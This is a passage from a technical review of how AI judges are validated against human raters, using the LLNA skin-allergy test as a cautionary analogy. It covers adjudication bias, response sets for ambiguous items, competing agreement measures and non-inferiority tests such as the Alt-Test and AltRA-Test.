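A plausible mechanism strengthens the case. Fat-soluble chemicals tend to be toxic to cells, and damaged skin releases signalling molecules that send immune cells to the lymph nodes. Cells there may then multiply even if the chemical causes no allergy, and the LLNA measures only the multiplication. Each step is well established, but nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence in the LLNA.

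There is evidence against another possible explanation, that the laboratory methods miss fat-soluble sensitisers because these dissolve poorly in watery media. All 13 fat-soluble chemicals that were positive in the LLNA and negative in one cell test, KeratinoSens, killed at least half the cells at some tested concentration, so they evidently reached the cells. The data don't rule out the possibility that some of the LLNA's "false positives" are weak sensitisers that the human tests missed. The experts accepted a negative patch test at a concentration of 25% but usually required 50% for a negative LLNA, and many of the disputed LLNA results were positive only at high concentrations.

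The original validation of the LLNA had little chance of finding the error. It included 63 fat-soluble chemicals, but only 20 had results from guinea pigs, the main comparison at the time. Only four of those 20 were negative in guinea pigs, and two of the four tested positive in the LLNA. Laboratories also generally used lower maximum concentrations then. Under the newer rules, isopropanol is the only one of the five standard negative chemicals in the LLNA guideline that still counts as clearly negative. OECD notes that DMSO, a recommended solvent, is now positive.

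Repeating the mouse test (the LLNA) would make such an error look more certain. If the LLNA gave a positive result for a harmless fat-soluble chemical 80% of the time, a majority of results would be positive 90% of the time with three tests and 94% with five. Any method that correctly classified the chemical as harmless would then be marked wrong. Natsch and colleagues illustrate this by scoring the human patch-test classes against the LLNA as if they were a new method. For fat-soluble chemicals, the human classes would have a sensitivity of only 0.55, and an evaluator might conclude that human data fail to predict skin allergy.

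### The same choices for human labels

AI evaluators face similar choices when people disagree about an item. The table shows what some of them achieve with raters who are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors on yes-or-no items:

| Reference | Labels per item | Items kept | Reference labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 100% | 93.9% |
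| Two raters, with a third as tie-breaker | 2.3 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Two raters, with a perfect expert as tie-breaker | 2.3 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Only items on which two raters agree | 2 | 74.5% | 97.0% |
| Only items on which three raters agree | 3 | 61.8% | 99.5% |

*SciIntBench* used a three-person majority, and *AMA-Bench* used adjudication by a third person where needed. For yes-or-no labels, having an ordinary rater break ties gives the same reference as a three-person vote but requires fewer labels, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. Adjudication improves on voting only if the adjudicator is better than the raters, for example someone with more expertise or time.

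A panel of experts can also discuss an item until they agree, as the toxicologists did for eight substances. Discussion can bring out a fact that only one person noticed, but a confident member can sway the others, and the final label doesn't show how much the panel had disagreed. Discussion would have added little on *MKA*, where the experts were nearly unanimous.

Evaluators can also score a judge only on items where people agree, much as the OECD dropped ethanol. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports such a score alongside the judge's overall agreement, which is a good use of consensus items because readers see both figures.

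The remaining option is to keep every label. If six people out of ten call a comment toxic, the reference for that comment is 60% toxic, and the evaluator can check whether the judge's answers have a similar spread, as Pandita and colleagues did with their simulated models. Keeping every label suits items on which people hold different views, but it treats careless mistakes as opinions and needs many raters. Evaluators can also record ambiguity by asking each rater for every label they find reasonable.

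None of these options removes a mistake that nearly all the raters make. To remove such a mistake, evaluators need a different kind of evidence, as toxicologists did when they compared the LLNA with human data.

### Dropping the disputed items

Suppose people agree on 70 of 100 items and dispute the other 30. A judge is right on 95% of the clear items and 65% of the disputed ones. Its accuracy on all 100 is

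$$0.70 \times 95\% + 0.30 \times 65\% = 86\%$$

but an evaluator who drops the disputed items will report 95%. The labels in the smaller set may be excellent. The score is still wrong as an estimate of how the judge will do in use, where nobody removes the hard items first.

Dropping disputed items can also reverse the ranking of two judges. A second judge that is right on 92% of the clear items and 80% of the disputed ones has an overall accuracy of 88.4%. That is higher than the first judge's overall accuracy, but the second judge scores lower than the first on the clear items alone.

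These examples assume that the disputed items have right answers. If more than one label is reasonable, accuracy may be undefined for those items, and leaving them out is defensible. The evaluator should then report how many items were left out and limit the claim about the judge's accuracy to clear cases.

When the missing items do have right answers, their possible effect on accuracy is easy to calculate. If a method were right on 85% of the 168 chemicals with a clear LLNA class, its accuracy on all 196 could be from 73% to 87%, depending on how it did on the other 28.

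### Re-examining only the disagreements

When a judge and a human label differ, it is natural to ask an expert who was right and correct the label if the judge was. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, the rater 85%, and their errors are independent. For 1,000 yes-or-no items, the counts would be:

| | Rater right | Rater wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 680 | 120 |
| Judge wrong | 170 | 30 |

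If an AI judge and the human labels agree on 710 of 1,000 items, the judge's first score is 71%. A perfect adjudicator then reviews the 290 disagreements and sides with the judge on 120, which raises the score to 83%, although the judge is right only 80% of the time. The extra three points come from 30 items that the judge and the human labels both got wrong, which the adjudicator didn't review because the labels matched.

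With a perfect adjudicator, the final score always exceeds the judge's accuracy by the share of items that the judge and the rater both got wrong. If the judge had learned the rater's habits and shared 12 of its 20 points of error with the rater, the score would be 92%. A worse adjudicator doesn't make the result more conservative either, because reviewing only the disagreements can never lower the score. An adjudicator who flipped a coin would side with the judge on 145 of the 290 disagreements and raise its score to 85.5%.

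Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. In its 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises companies not to use results revised in this way to estimate a new test's sensitivity, specificity or agreement with an existing test. The revision relies on the false assumption that two tests that agree must both be right.

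Rechecking human labels only where an AI judge disagrees could considerably lower the judge's measured error rate. In the MT-Bench experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people were willing to change 34% of the choices that GPT-4 disputed. Updating those labels would remove about a third of GPT-4's apparent errors, but the pairs where the person and GPT-4 agreed would remain unchecked.

Adjudicating between two human raters does not have this flaw, because the choice of items to review doesn't depend on the judge's answers. An evaluator who wants to review disagreements with the judge can correct for the flaw by also reviewing a random sample of the agreements. In the example, about 4.2% of the 710 agreements are shared errors, so a sample of 100 would contain about four on average. Scaling that up would bring the estimate back to about 80%, but it would be imprecise because the sample contains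 so few errors.

Natsch and colleagues' work on the LLNA has a milder version of the problem. Besides the comparisons with human data, they reviewed the evidence on the LLNA's positive results one chemical at a time and identified eight likely false positives among 33 fat-soluble chemicals and four among 102 others. Because they reviewed only positives, they could not find sensitisers that the LLNA had missed. Relabelling those 12 chemicals as non-sensitisers would therefore correct the reference in only one direction and favour methods that give fewer positive results.

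## Experiments on agreement measures when several labels can be right

Majority votes and adjudication assume that each item has one right label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways this assumption can fail. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Guerdan and colleagues tested how much the choice of agreement measure matters for such items, first with five judges of toxic comments and then on a wider set of tasks.

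### Forced choices and response sets

In a forced choice, a rater must pick one label even if several seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues propose response sets instead, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply.

Their model of human ratings has three steps. Each rater has a stable view, the set of labels they would mark every time if they took care. A slip may change that set. In a forced choice, the rater then picks one label from the set. In symbols,

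$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the share of raters with each stable view, $E$ gives the chance of each slip, $F$ gives the chance that a rater with a certain set picks each label, and $O$ is the resulting split of forced choices.

Suppose 100 people rate a comment. Thirty find only "toxic" reasonable, 50 find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 20 would accept either. Five of the 50 misread the comment and mark it "toxic", and 15 of the 20 who would accept either label pick "not toxic". The vote is then 40 for "toxic" and 60 for "not toxic", although half of the raters would accept "toxic" on a careful reading.

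In the model, people with the same view have the same error rate and the same chance of picking each label they consider acceptable. Real raters probably differ, since a strict person may pick "toxic" whenever they are in doubt.

### Why a Maybe option helps

Two items can have the same forced choices even if people see them very differently. In this invented example, raters who find both answers reasonable toss a coin:

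| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Yes is reasonable | 60% | 20% |
| Only No is reasonable | 40% | 0% |
| Both are reasonable | 0% | 80% |
| Votes with Yes/No options | 60% Yes, 40% No | 60% Yes, 40% No |
| Votes with Yes/No/Maybe options | 60% Yes, 40% No | 20% Yes, 80% Maybe |

People are sharply divided about item 1 and mostly undecided about item 2, but both items get the same split of Yes and No votes. Hiring more raters wouldn't help the evaluator tell the items apart, and neither would knowing that undecided raters are equally likely to vote Yes or No. The evaluator would have to work out the shares of people who think Yes, think No or are undecided. Two of these shares are unknown (the third follows from them), and the percentage of Yes votes is only one number.

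Guerdan and colleagues prove this in general. Even if raters make no mistakes, an evaluator can recover their views from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, with a separate option for every possible response set. For a Yes/No question, that requires a Maybe option and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. Without the instruction, some raters will use Maybe to mean "I don't know".

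Adding a Maybe option doesn't supply rules that are missing from the instructions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven tasks with graded scales. As an exploratory explanation, the paper suggests that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Shared errors among the judges would produce the same pattern.

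### Three kinds of measure

The usual measure is the hit rate, the share of items on which the judge's most common label matches the majority label. Evaluators often apply kappa and alpha to the same majority labels.

Other measures use soft labels, the share of raters who chose each option. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(h\,\|\,j)=\sum_k h_k \ln\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

where $h_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ and $j_k$ is the share of the judge's repeated answers that gave it. It is zero when the two distributions match.

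The hit rate and the KL divergence can rank judges differently. Suppose people split 60/30/10 over three labels. One judge splits 80/10/10 and another 40/50/10. Only the first judge's top label matches the majority label, but the second judge has the lower divergence, 0.09 against 0.16.

The third kind of measure compares response sets. Let $\Omega_k$ be the share of answers that mark option $k$ as reasonable. These shares can add up to more than 100%, because one answer can mark several options. The squared error for an item is

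$$\sum_k(\Omega^J_k-\Omega^H_k)^2$$

where $J$ stands for the judge and $H$ for people. The evaluator averages it over all items.

Guerdan and colleagues give an example in which this error and the KL divergence disagree. It appears here with one figure corrected. In doubt, people pick "not toxic" and both judges pick "toxic":

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 40% | 0% | 40% |
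| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Both are reasonable | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Forced choice of "toxic" | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| "Toxic" marked as reasonable | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| "Not toxic" marked as reasonable | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| KL divergence from people | – | 0 | 0.02 |
| Squared error on response sets | – | 0.17 | 0 |

Judge B's response sets match people's exactly, but it scores lower than Judge A on forced-choice agreement because it picks a different label than people do when more than one fits. Judge A differs from people both in its response sets and in how it picks among labels that fit, but the two differences cancel out in its forced choices.

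Guerdan and colleagues also prove that any two measures can produce opposite rankings unless one rises whenever the other does. The proof needs only one item, so it shows that reversals are possible but not how common they are.

### Estimating the distributions

Squared error works well with few raters. If a share $p$ of the population would mark an option and an evaluator asks $n$ people, chance variation adds the same amount, $p(1-p)/n$, to every judge's expected error, so it doesn't favour any judge on average. It can still change the ranking in a small sample.

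Measuring error from a small sample of answers favours judges that always give the same answer, because sampling adds nothing to their expected error. Guerdan and colleagues asked each model for ten answers per item, which can add as much as 0.025 per option to the expected error of a judge whose answers vary. The KL divergence has a worse problem because it becomes infinite if the judge's ten answers omit a label that people used, unless the evaluator adjusts the zero frequencies.

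It also matters which distribution comes first in the formula. The main text of the later version of the study recommends $D(h\,\|\,j)$, but according to a caption in its appendix, $D(j\,\|\,h)$ performed well and $D(h\,\|\,j)$ performed poorly. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the first version recommended, seems the safer choice because it treats the two distributions alike and is always finite.

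Keeping a judge's full distribution of scores can be useful even when the evaluator wants only one score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that taking the mean of that distribution consistently worked better than taking the most likely score.

### Simulated judges

Guerdan and colleagues first studied the effect of forced choices in simulations with 100 items and 50 judges. They drew people's views at random and created each judge by adding a different amount of noise to those views.

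When the task was fully specified, or when people and judges resolved doubt in the same direction, every measure led to similarly good choices of judge. When people and judges resolved doubt in opposite directions, the hit rate and similar measures led to poor choices, partly because several judges tied for the top score. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three on an underspecified task.

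Slips had less effect on the ranking of judges. But the simulation left out errors that judges and people share, because the simulated judges made no slips and their noise was unrelated to people's slips. Slips also distorted estimates of how common a property was, mainly when most slips went in the same direction.

### Toxic comments

The first version of the study used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The collection didn't include response sets, so Guerdan and colleagues had to guess how many raters were undecided. They repeated the analysis with different values of $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".

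The experiments scored each judge by its decision consistency, the share of comments on which it would make the same allow-or-remove decision as people. A comment counts as toxic if the share of people who would accept that label reaches a cutoff, such as 50%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best hit rate of the five judges at every value of $\beta$, because changing $\beta$ doesn't change anyone's forced choice. It also had the best decision consistency at $\beta = 0$. At $\beta = 0.3$, Mistral Small had the best consistency and Sonnet's was 34.5% lower, which is the source of the 34% loss in the paper's abstract.

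The opposite mistake, overestimating how undecided people were, could do more harm. At $\beta = 0$, Mistral Small's consistency was 90% worse than Sonnet's, so an evaluator who made this mistake could end up with a much worse judge.

The right value of $\beta$ for people is unknown. Guerdan and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for the judges by asking them both kinds of question and got 0.32 for Sonnet, 0.44 for Mistral Small, and 0.04 to 0.11 for the other three. They consider 0.3 plausible for people because Sonnet and Mistral Small agreed best with human ratings. This is weak evidence, since two models can give similar forced choices for different reasons, as the example of judges A and B shows.

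Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05, with a cutoff of 50%, doubled the estimated share of toxic comments. If a share $p$ of people chose "toxic", the share who would accept it is $p + \beta(1-p)$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a comment reaches the cutoff once 47.4% of people choose "toxic", instead of 50%. The doubling therefore implies that about as many comments fell between 47.4% and 50% as above 50%. The estimate would change less in a collection with fewer borderline comments.

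### Eleven tasks

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues extended the work to 11 tasks and nine commercial models. Besides toxicity, the tasks covered logical relations between sentences, summary quality, factual accuracy and chatbot replies. The largest loss from selecting a judge by forced choices was 31%.

The size of the loss varied by task. On SNLI, one of the collections of sentence pairs, Cohen's kappa and the error in estimated prevalence ranked the same judge best. For the fluency of summaries, one version of the KL divergence ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo best, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. The models differed in how they resolved doubt about fluency, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.1 to 0.53.

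The better version of the KL divergence did nearly as well as squared error on response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Above that, squared error led to better choices. Squared error performed almost as well when the researchers estimated $\beta$ from a small sample with both kinds of rating.

These results have three weaknesses. First, the researchers still constructed the human response sets from forced choices and an assumed $\beta$ instead of collecting real ones. They then used these sets both to calculate the squared error and to define the best judge, which gave squared error an advantage over measures that used only the forced choices.

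Second, $\beta$ was the same for every item in a task. In the Yes/No example, it should be 0 for item 1, where nobody is undecided, and 1 for item 2, where everyone who voted No would also accept Yes. A constant $\beta$ makes clear items look doubtful. Setting $\beta$ to 0.3 implies that 30% of people would accept "toxic" for a comment that everyone called harmless. With a cutoff of 30% or lower, every comment in the collection would then count as toxic. Some of the reported losses may come from cases like this.

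Third, the adjustment went in only one direction. The model included the possibility that people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", but not the possibility that people who chose "toxic" had doubts.

The experiments show that an evaluator who ignores indeterminacy can choose the wrong judge, but they don't show how often this happens or how much worse the chosen judge usually is. To find out, researchers would need to collect both forced choices and response sets from the same people.

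*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) provides independent evidence that the answer format affects what AI judges detect. It studied pairs of sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. In BLiMP, an English benchmark, people did not adequately support the intended answer for 5.5% of pairs. A panel of models that had to choose the better sentence flagged only 1.7% of all pairs. Models that rated each sentence separately found 38–52% of the disputed pairs, but also raised more false alarms. Like response sets, separate ratings allow a model to accept both sentences.

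A judge's rank also depends on the dataset. Norman and colleagues found that it could differ by up to 14 places between benchmarks, and they recommend using at least two with different kinds of labels.

### Filtering items or estimating a rate

Guerdan and colleagues tested judges for two uses. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to allow, so each decision matters. In prevalence estimation, the evaluator estimates how common a property is, such as the share of attacks that make a chatbot produce toxic text, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

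Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are toxic:

| | Toxic outputs missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Right decisions | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 60 | 88% | 20% |
| Judge B | 50 | 0 | 95% | 15% |

Judge B is the better filter, but judge A estimates the rate of toxic outputs more accurately because its errors balance in this set. They may not balance in another. If an attack makes nearly all the outputs toxic, judge A will have few harmless ones to flag by mistake, so it will underestimate the rate.

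A judge's design can also change the direction of its errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models graded 600 answers as right or wrong with different prompts. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points, while accuracy seldom changed much. Two studies with equally accurate judges could therefore report different success rates for the same system.

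An evaluator who knows how the results will be used can measure performance on that use directly. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several judge decisions into one label per response and calculates its main results from those labels. The paper checks the final labels against human ratings because the rule for combining decisions could be wrong even when most of the decisions are right. Squared error on response sets is more useful when the judge may have several uses or nobody has chosen a cutoff.

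### When one label is enough

Many evaluators would object that they need one target label per item, because a filter has to allow or remove a comment and a regulator has to put a chemical in a class. Guerdan and colleagues partly accept this, since their own tests turn each item into a yes or a no. But they base that label on how many people would accept "toxic" rather than on how many chose it, which is the usual practice.

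A platform that wants to remove anything a substantial minority could reasonably call toxic should ask for response sets. If the platform wants to follow the most common verdict, the majority of forced choices already gives that, and adding $\beta$ would only introduce a guess.

One label is also enough when the question has a right answer and people disagree because they make mistakes. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) includes one task with a right answer and one without. In the first, people used AI to reproduce a target image, so raters could compare the result with the target. In the second, raters judged how funny they personally found an acronym. More careful raters should agree more about the image, but there is no reason to expect them to agree about how funny the acronym is.

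Even when a single label is appropriate, the rule for producing it can affect how a judge is evaluated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports one comparison in which judges scored 0.46 levels below the human labels when the researchers rounded average ratings to the nearest whole level, with halves going up. The gap was 0.23 levels against the unrounded averages and almost zero when they rounded down. Much of the judges' apparent strictness therefore came from rounding.

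Response sets may be easier than a forced choice for a Yes/No question, because an undecided rater doesn't have to pick a side. But a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from a few raters. Guerdan and colleagues had eight ratings per summary, so they reduced the five points to two categories. For a new Yes/No task, a clearly defined Maybe option is simpler and gives the same information.

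## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

Whichever measure evaluators use, they still have to decide what score is good enough. A general rule such as "kappa must be at least 0.6" can't settle this, because human agreement varies so much between tasks. People rating loneliness have an alpha of 0.90 with each other, so a judge that had an alpha of 0.6 with them would be much worse than another person. But a judge with an alpha of 0.6 would be much better than another person at rating the safety of chatbot conversations, where people have an alpha of 0.20 with each other.

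Several research groups have therefore replaced the threshold with a comparison between the judge and one more human rater. Most use a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin allows for some loss of quality because a judge costs much less than a person. A judge passes only if the labels show that any loss is within the margin, so it can fail either because it is worse than that or because there were too few labels to tell.

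### Leaving out one rater at a time

In the Alternative Annotator Test, or Alt-Test, Calderon and colleagues leave out one human rater at a time and check whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. For labels such as "toxic", closeness is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal say whether six comments are toxic:

| Comment | Ann | Ben | Cal | Judge |
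|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | No |

With Ann left out, the judge and Ann are each compared with Ben and Cal. On comment 4, Ben and Cal both said No, and the judge agreed with them while Ann did not. On comment 5, Ann is closer to them than the judge is. The other four comments are ties, including 2 and 6, where Ben and Cal disagree and any answer matches one of them. The judge and Ann are therefore each at least as close as the other on five of the six comments.

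Six comments are too few for a test, so suppose each row occurs 20 times in a set of 120 comments. For each rater, a paired t-test checks whether the rater's lead over the judge is smaller than the margin:

| Left out | Judge at least as close | Rater at least as close | Rater's lead | p-value, margin 0.1 | p-value, margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 83% | 83% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Ben | 83% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
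| Cal | 83% | 67% | −0.17 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Running three tests gives the judge three chances to win by luck. The Alt-Test corrects for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which here requires a p-value below about 0.009 for one win and, for two wins, a second p-value below about 0.018. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. With a margin of 0.1, it wins only against Cal, so it fails, although it would have passed without the correction. With a margin of 0.2, it wins against Ann and Cal and passes, even though Ben is clearly better than the judge.

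Calderon and colleagues suggest margins of 0.2 for replacing experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. When they tested four models at different margins, nearly every model failed on nearly every dataset at margins below 0.05, and nearly every one passed at margins above 0.3.

The study tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was a subset of MT-Bench, where GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items and two experts agreed with each other on 66%. This subset had only 120 items and about two raters per item, so "the remaining raters" usually meant one person. GPT-4o may have failed there more because labels were scarce than because it judged poorly.

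Ties can also help a bad judge pass. When experts scored the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, the majority score was 5 for 89% of the summaries. A judge that always answered 5 would pass because it would tie or win on at least those items. Mistral 7B, the only model whose scores were similarly lopsided, passed on consistency, although its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.12 across the whole dataset. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving more weight to items with rare labels in such cases.

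### Swapping one label in a panel

The Alt-Test requires each rater to label a fair number of items, and many datasets don't meet this condition. In one collection of persuasiveness ratings, no rater labelled more than two of the items used for testing. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for such data. It ignores who gave each label and works as follows:

1. Draw items at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
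2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Make a copy of these three labels and replace one of them with the judge's label.
4. Calculate alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels.

The computer repeats this 300 times. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. For panels of three, the default margin is

$$\varepsilon = 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

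so the judge may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%. If people have an alpha of 0.90, the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.89. If people have an alpha of 0.20, it may fall to 0.12.

The panel figure understates how much worse the judge itself can be. In a mixed panel, two of the three pairs include the judge and the third is still two people. If the judge uses each label as often as people do, a formula in the paper's appendix reduces to

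$$\alpha_{\text{mixed}}-\alpha_{\text{human}} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,(\alpha_{\text{judge–human}}-\alpha_{\text{human}})$$

The judge can therefore disagree with people up to 15% more than they disagree with each other.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where each item had a known right label. They varied how often people and the judge gave a random label instead of the right one. With 200 items and four possible labels, judges that were more accurate than people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better judges passed 88% of the time. On yes-or-no tasks with 200 items, their pass rate fell to 82%. At the same rate of wrong passes, the AltRA-Test passed more of the better judges than the Alt-Test, especially when there were few items.

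The low rate of wrong passes is partly due to the small number of items. In one simulated case, people gave a random label 40% of the time and the judge did so 50% of the time, and the judge passed in 8% of runs. The formula above gives an alpha of 0.30 between the judge and people, compared with 0.36 among people. That difference is within the margin, so with thousands of items the judge would pass almost every time. Any non-inferiority test is designed to accept a judge that is only slightly worse than people, so more data won't screen out such a judge.

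### Eighteen models on twenty datasets

On real data, the result depended mostly on the task. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on the 20 datasets listed earlier, using 300 items from each. When prompted to reason step by step, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. Every judge passed at predicting the star ratings people gave restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, hate speech, image captions or loneliness. When Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied one label in three for persuasiveness, alpha fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

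Adding the judge raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passes, so these judges seem to have matched the group better than a typical extra rater would. In 12 others, alpha fell, and the judge passed only because of the margin.

When each judge used its best prompt, the number of passes rose to 95. This figure is less convincing because trying up to five prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass by luck. An evaluator could avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and running the test on another.

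Only CIFAR-10H, the set of photos with official labels, can show whether the judges that pass are accurate. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 did, but most of them were easy to reject: in 33 of the 45 combinations, the judge reduced the panel's alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, far outside the margin of about 0.01. The photos also have clear right answers, so we can learn little from this check about how the test performs on subjective tasks.

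### Judges that are more consistent than people

Both tests accept a judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model can blend into a group of raters. In its Statistical Turing Test, the model's labels replace each person's full set of labels in turn. The model passes only if the average alpha of these mixed groups is within a margin of the human group's alpha, above or below.

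A model passed this test on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on PolitiFact, a set of fact-checked political statements (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data were insufficient to show that the model blended in with the human raters, but this doesn't prove that it stood out from them.

The margin is also hard to justify. According to Omar and colleagues, it is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a factor for which He and colleagues recommend no value. If the two groups agreed equally well, the margin would be zero and no model could pass.

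Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, put unusually consistent judges in a class of their own. They compared 54 models with three experts who graded 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right. After dropping the models whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the experts' average, they calculated

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the experts, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between experts. They called 23 models "human-like" because z was between −1 and 1, and four "super-consistent" because it was above 1. Both classes count as top-tier judges.

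These classes deserve little weight. Three experts give only three kappas, too few for a dependable standard deviation. Bagel 34B counted as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, although GPT-4.5 had a kappa of 0.806 and counted as human-like. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1.5 moved all four super-consistent models into the human-like class. The z-scores also don't match the formula. A Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 had a z-score of almost exactly zero, even though the experts averaged 0.801. Han and colleagues write that the human average shifts with the model in the group, but their formula for it uses only pairs of people.

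They also point out that their method can't show whether a super-consistent judge is more reliable than people or ignores subtleties that people notice. Whether such a judge should pass depends on its job. If the evaluator needs one good label per item, it makes no sense to reject a judge for agreeing with people too well. If the labels are supposed to reflect how much people differ, an overly consistent judge would hide that variation. The tests gave very different results for the same 11 judges on DICES-350, the chatbot safety data:

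| Test | What it compares | Result for a judge that clearly raises agreement | Judges accepted on DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-Test | Judge and each rater, by closeness to the others | Pass | 9 |
| AltRA-Test | Panels with and without one judge label per item | Pass | 4 |
| Statistical Turing Test | Groups with and without the judge in one person's place | Fail | 2 |
| *Judge's Verdict* | Judge's kappa and the spread of human kappas | Separate class | Not tested |

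Across nine datasets, the Alt-Test and the AltRA-Test gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. They differed most on DICES-350 and on EPIC, a set of irony labels, where nine of 11 judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the Alt-Test. Agreement among human raters is low on both datasets, with an alpha of only 0.20. When agreement is that low, whether a judge passes seems to depend as much on the choice of test as on the judge.

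### Three ways a pass can mislead

When human raters barely agree, a judge that guesses can replace one of them without lowering agreement much. Omar and colleagues simulated a judge that gave random labels. It passed the AltRA-Test in 62–92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, in 6–12% when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in none when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. They therefore recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

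That floor seems sensible. By the formula above, a judge that guesses in the same proportions as people is within the margin whenever human alpha is below 0.13. With enough items, it would therefore pass even at some alphas where it never passed in the simulations. Five of the 20 real datasets are below the floor, and they account for 39 of the 201 combinations. On SOMOS, a set of speech quality ratings with a human alpha of 0.05, all seven judges passed with their best prompts, but this is almost no evidence that they can assess speech.

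When raters share errors, a test based on agreement can pass a flawed judge and fail a perfect one, even if the raters agree well. Suppose every rater mislabels the same 10% of yes-or-no items and is right on 95% of the rest, and that the two labels are equally common. Two raters then agree on 91.5% of items. A judge with the same weaknesses would also agree with each rater on 91.5% of items, and with enough items it would pass the AltRA-Test. A judge that was always right would fail because it would agree with each rater on only 85.5% of items.

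Omar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their test still worked fairly well in simulations where people were drawn to tempting wrong labels. It passed 91% of the better judges when the judge didn't share this bias, and 2% of the worse ones whether or not the judge shared it. But people's mistakes in these simulations were spread across all the items, so the majority was often right, which protected the test. It loses that protection if nearly everyone gets the same items wrong.

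A judge can also pass while ignoring a minority of raters. Omar and colleagues simulated raters from two groups that had different right answers. Judges that followed the larger group passed at high rates, even when they were somewhat noisier than people. Judges that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if they were less noisy than people. The Alt-Test has a similar weakness, since a judge has to beat only half of the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to certain raters or to items that even one person flagged.

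Omar's group offers two variants of the AltRA-Test for this problem. One runs the test separately within each demographic group of raters. On DICES-350, four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 groups. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. This could be a real difference, but they failed narrowly, and even a good judge is likely to fail at least one of 13 tests.

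The other variant is an equivalence test, which also fails judges that raise agreement too much. It needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly wider margin than the default, a judge exactly as noisy as people passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300. The test also doesn't show whose views a judge represents, because a judge could follow only the larger group and leave overall agreement unchanged.

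### Does a wider margin reward bad labels?

The AltRA-Test allows a larger loss when raters disagree more. Calderon and colleagues, who all worked on both tests, gave the opposite advice for the Alt-Test, recommending a smaller margin when agreement is low.

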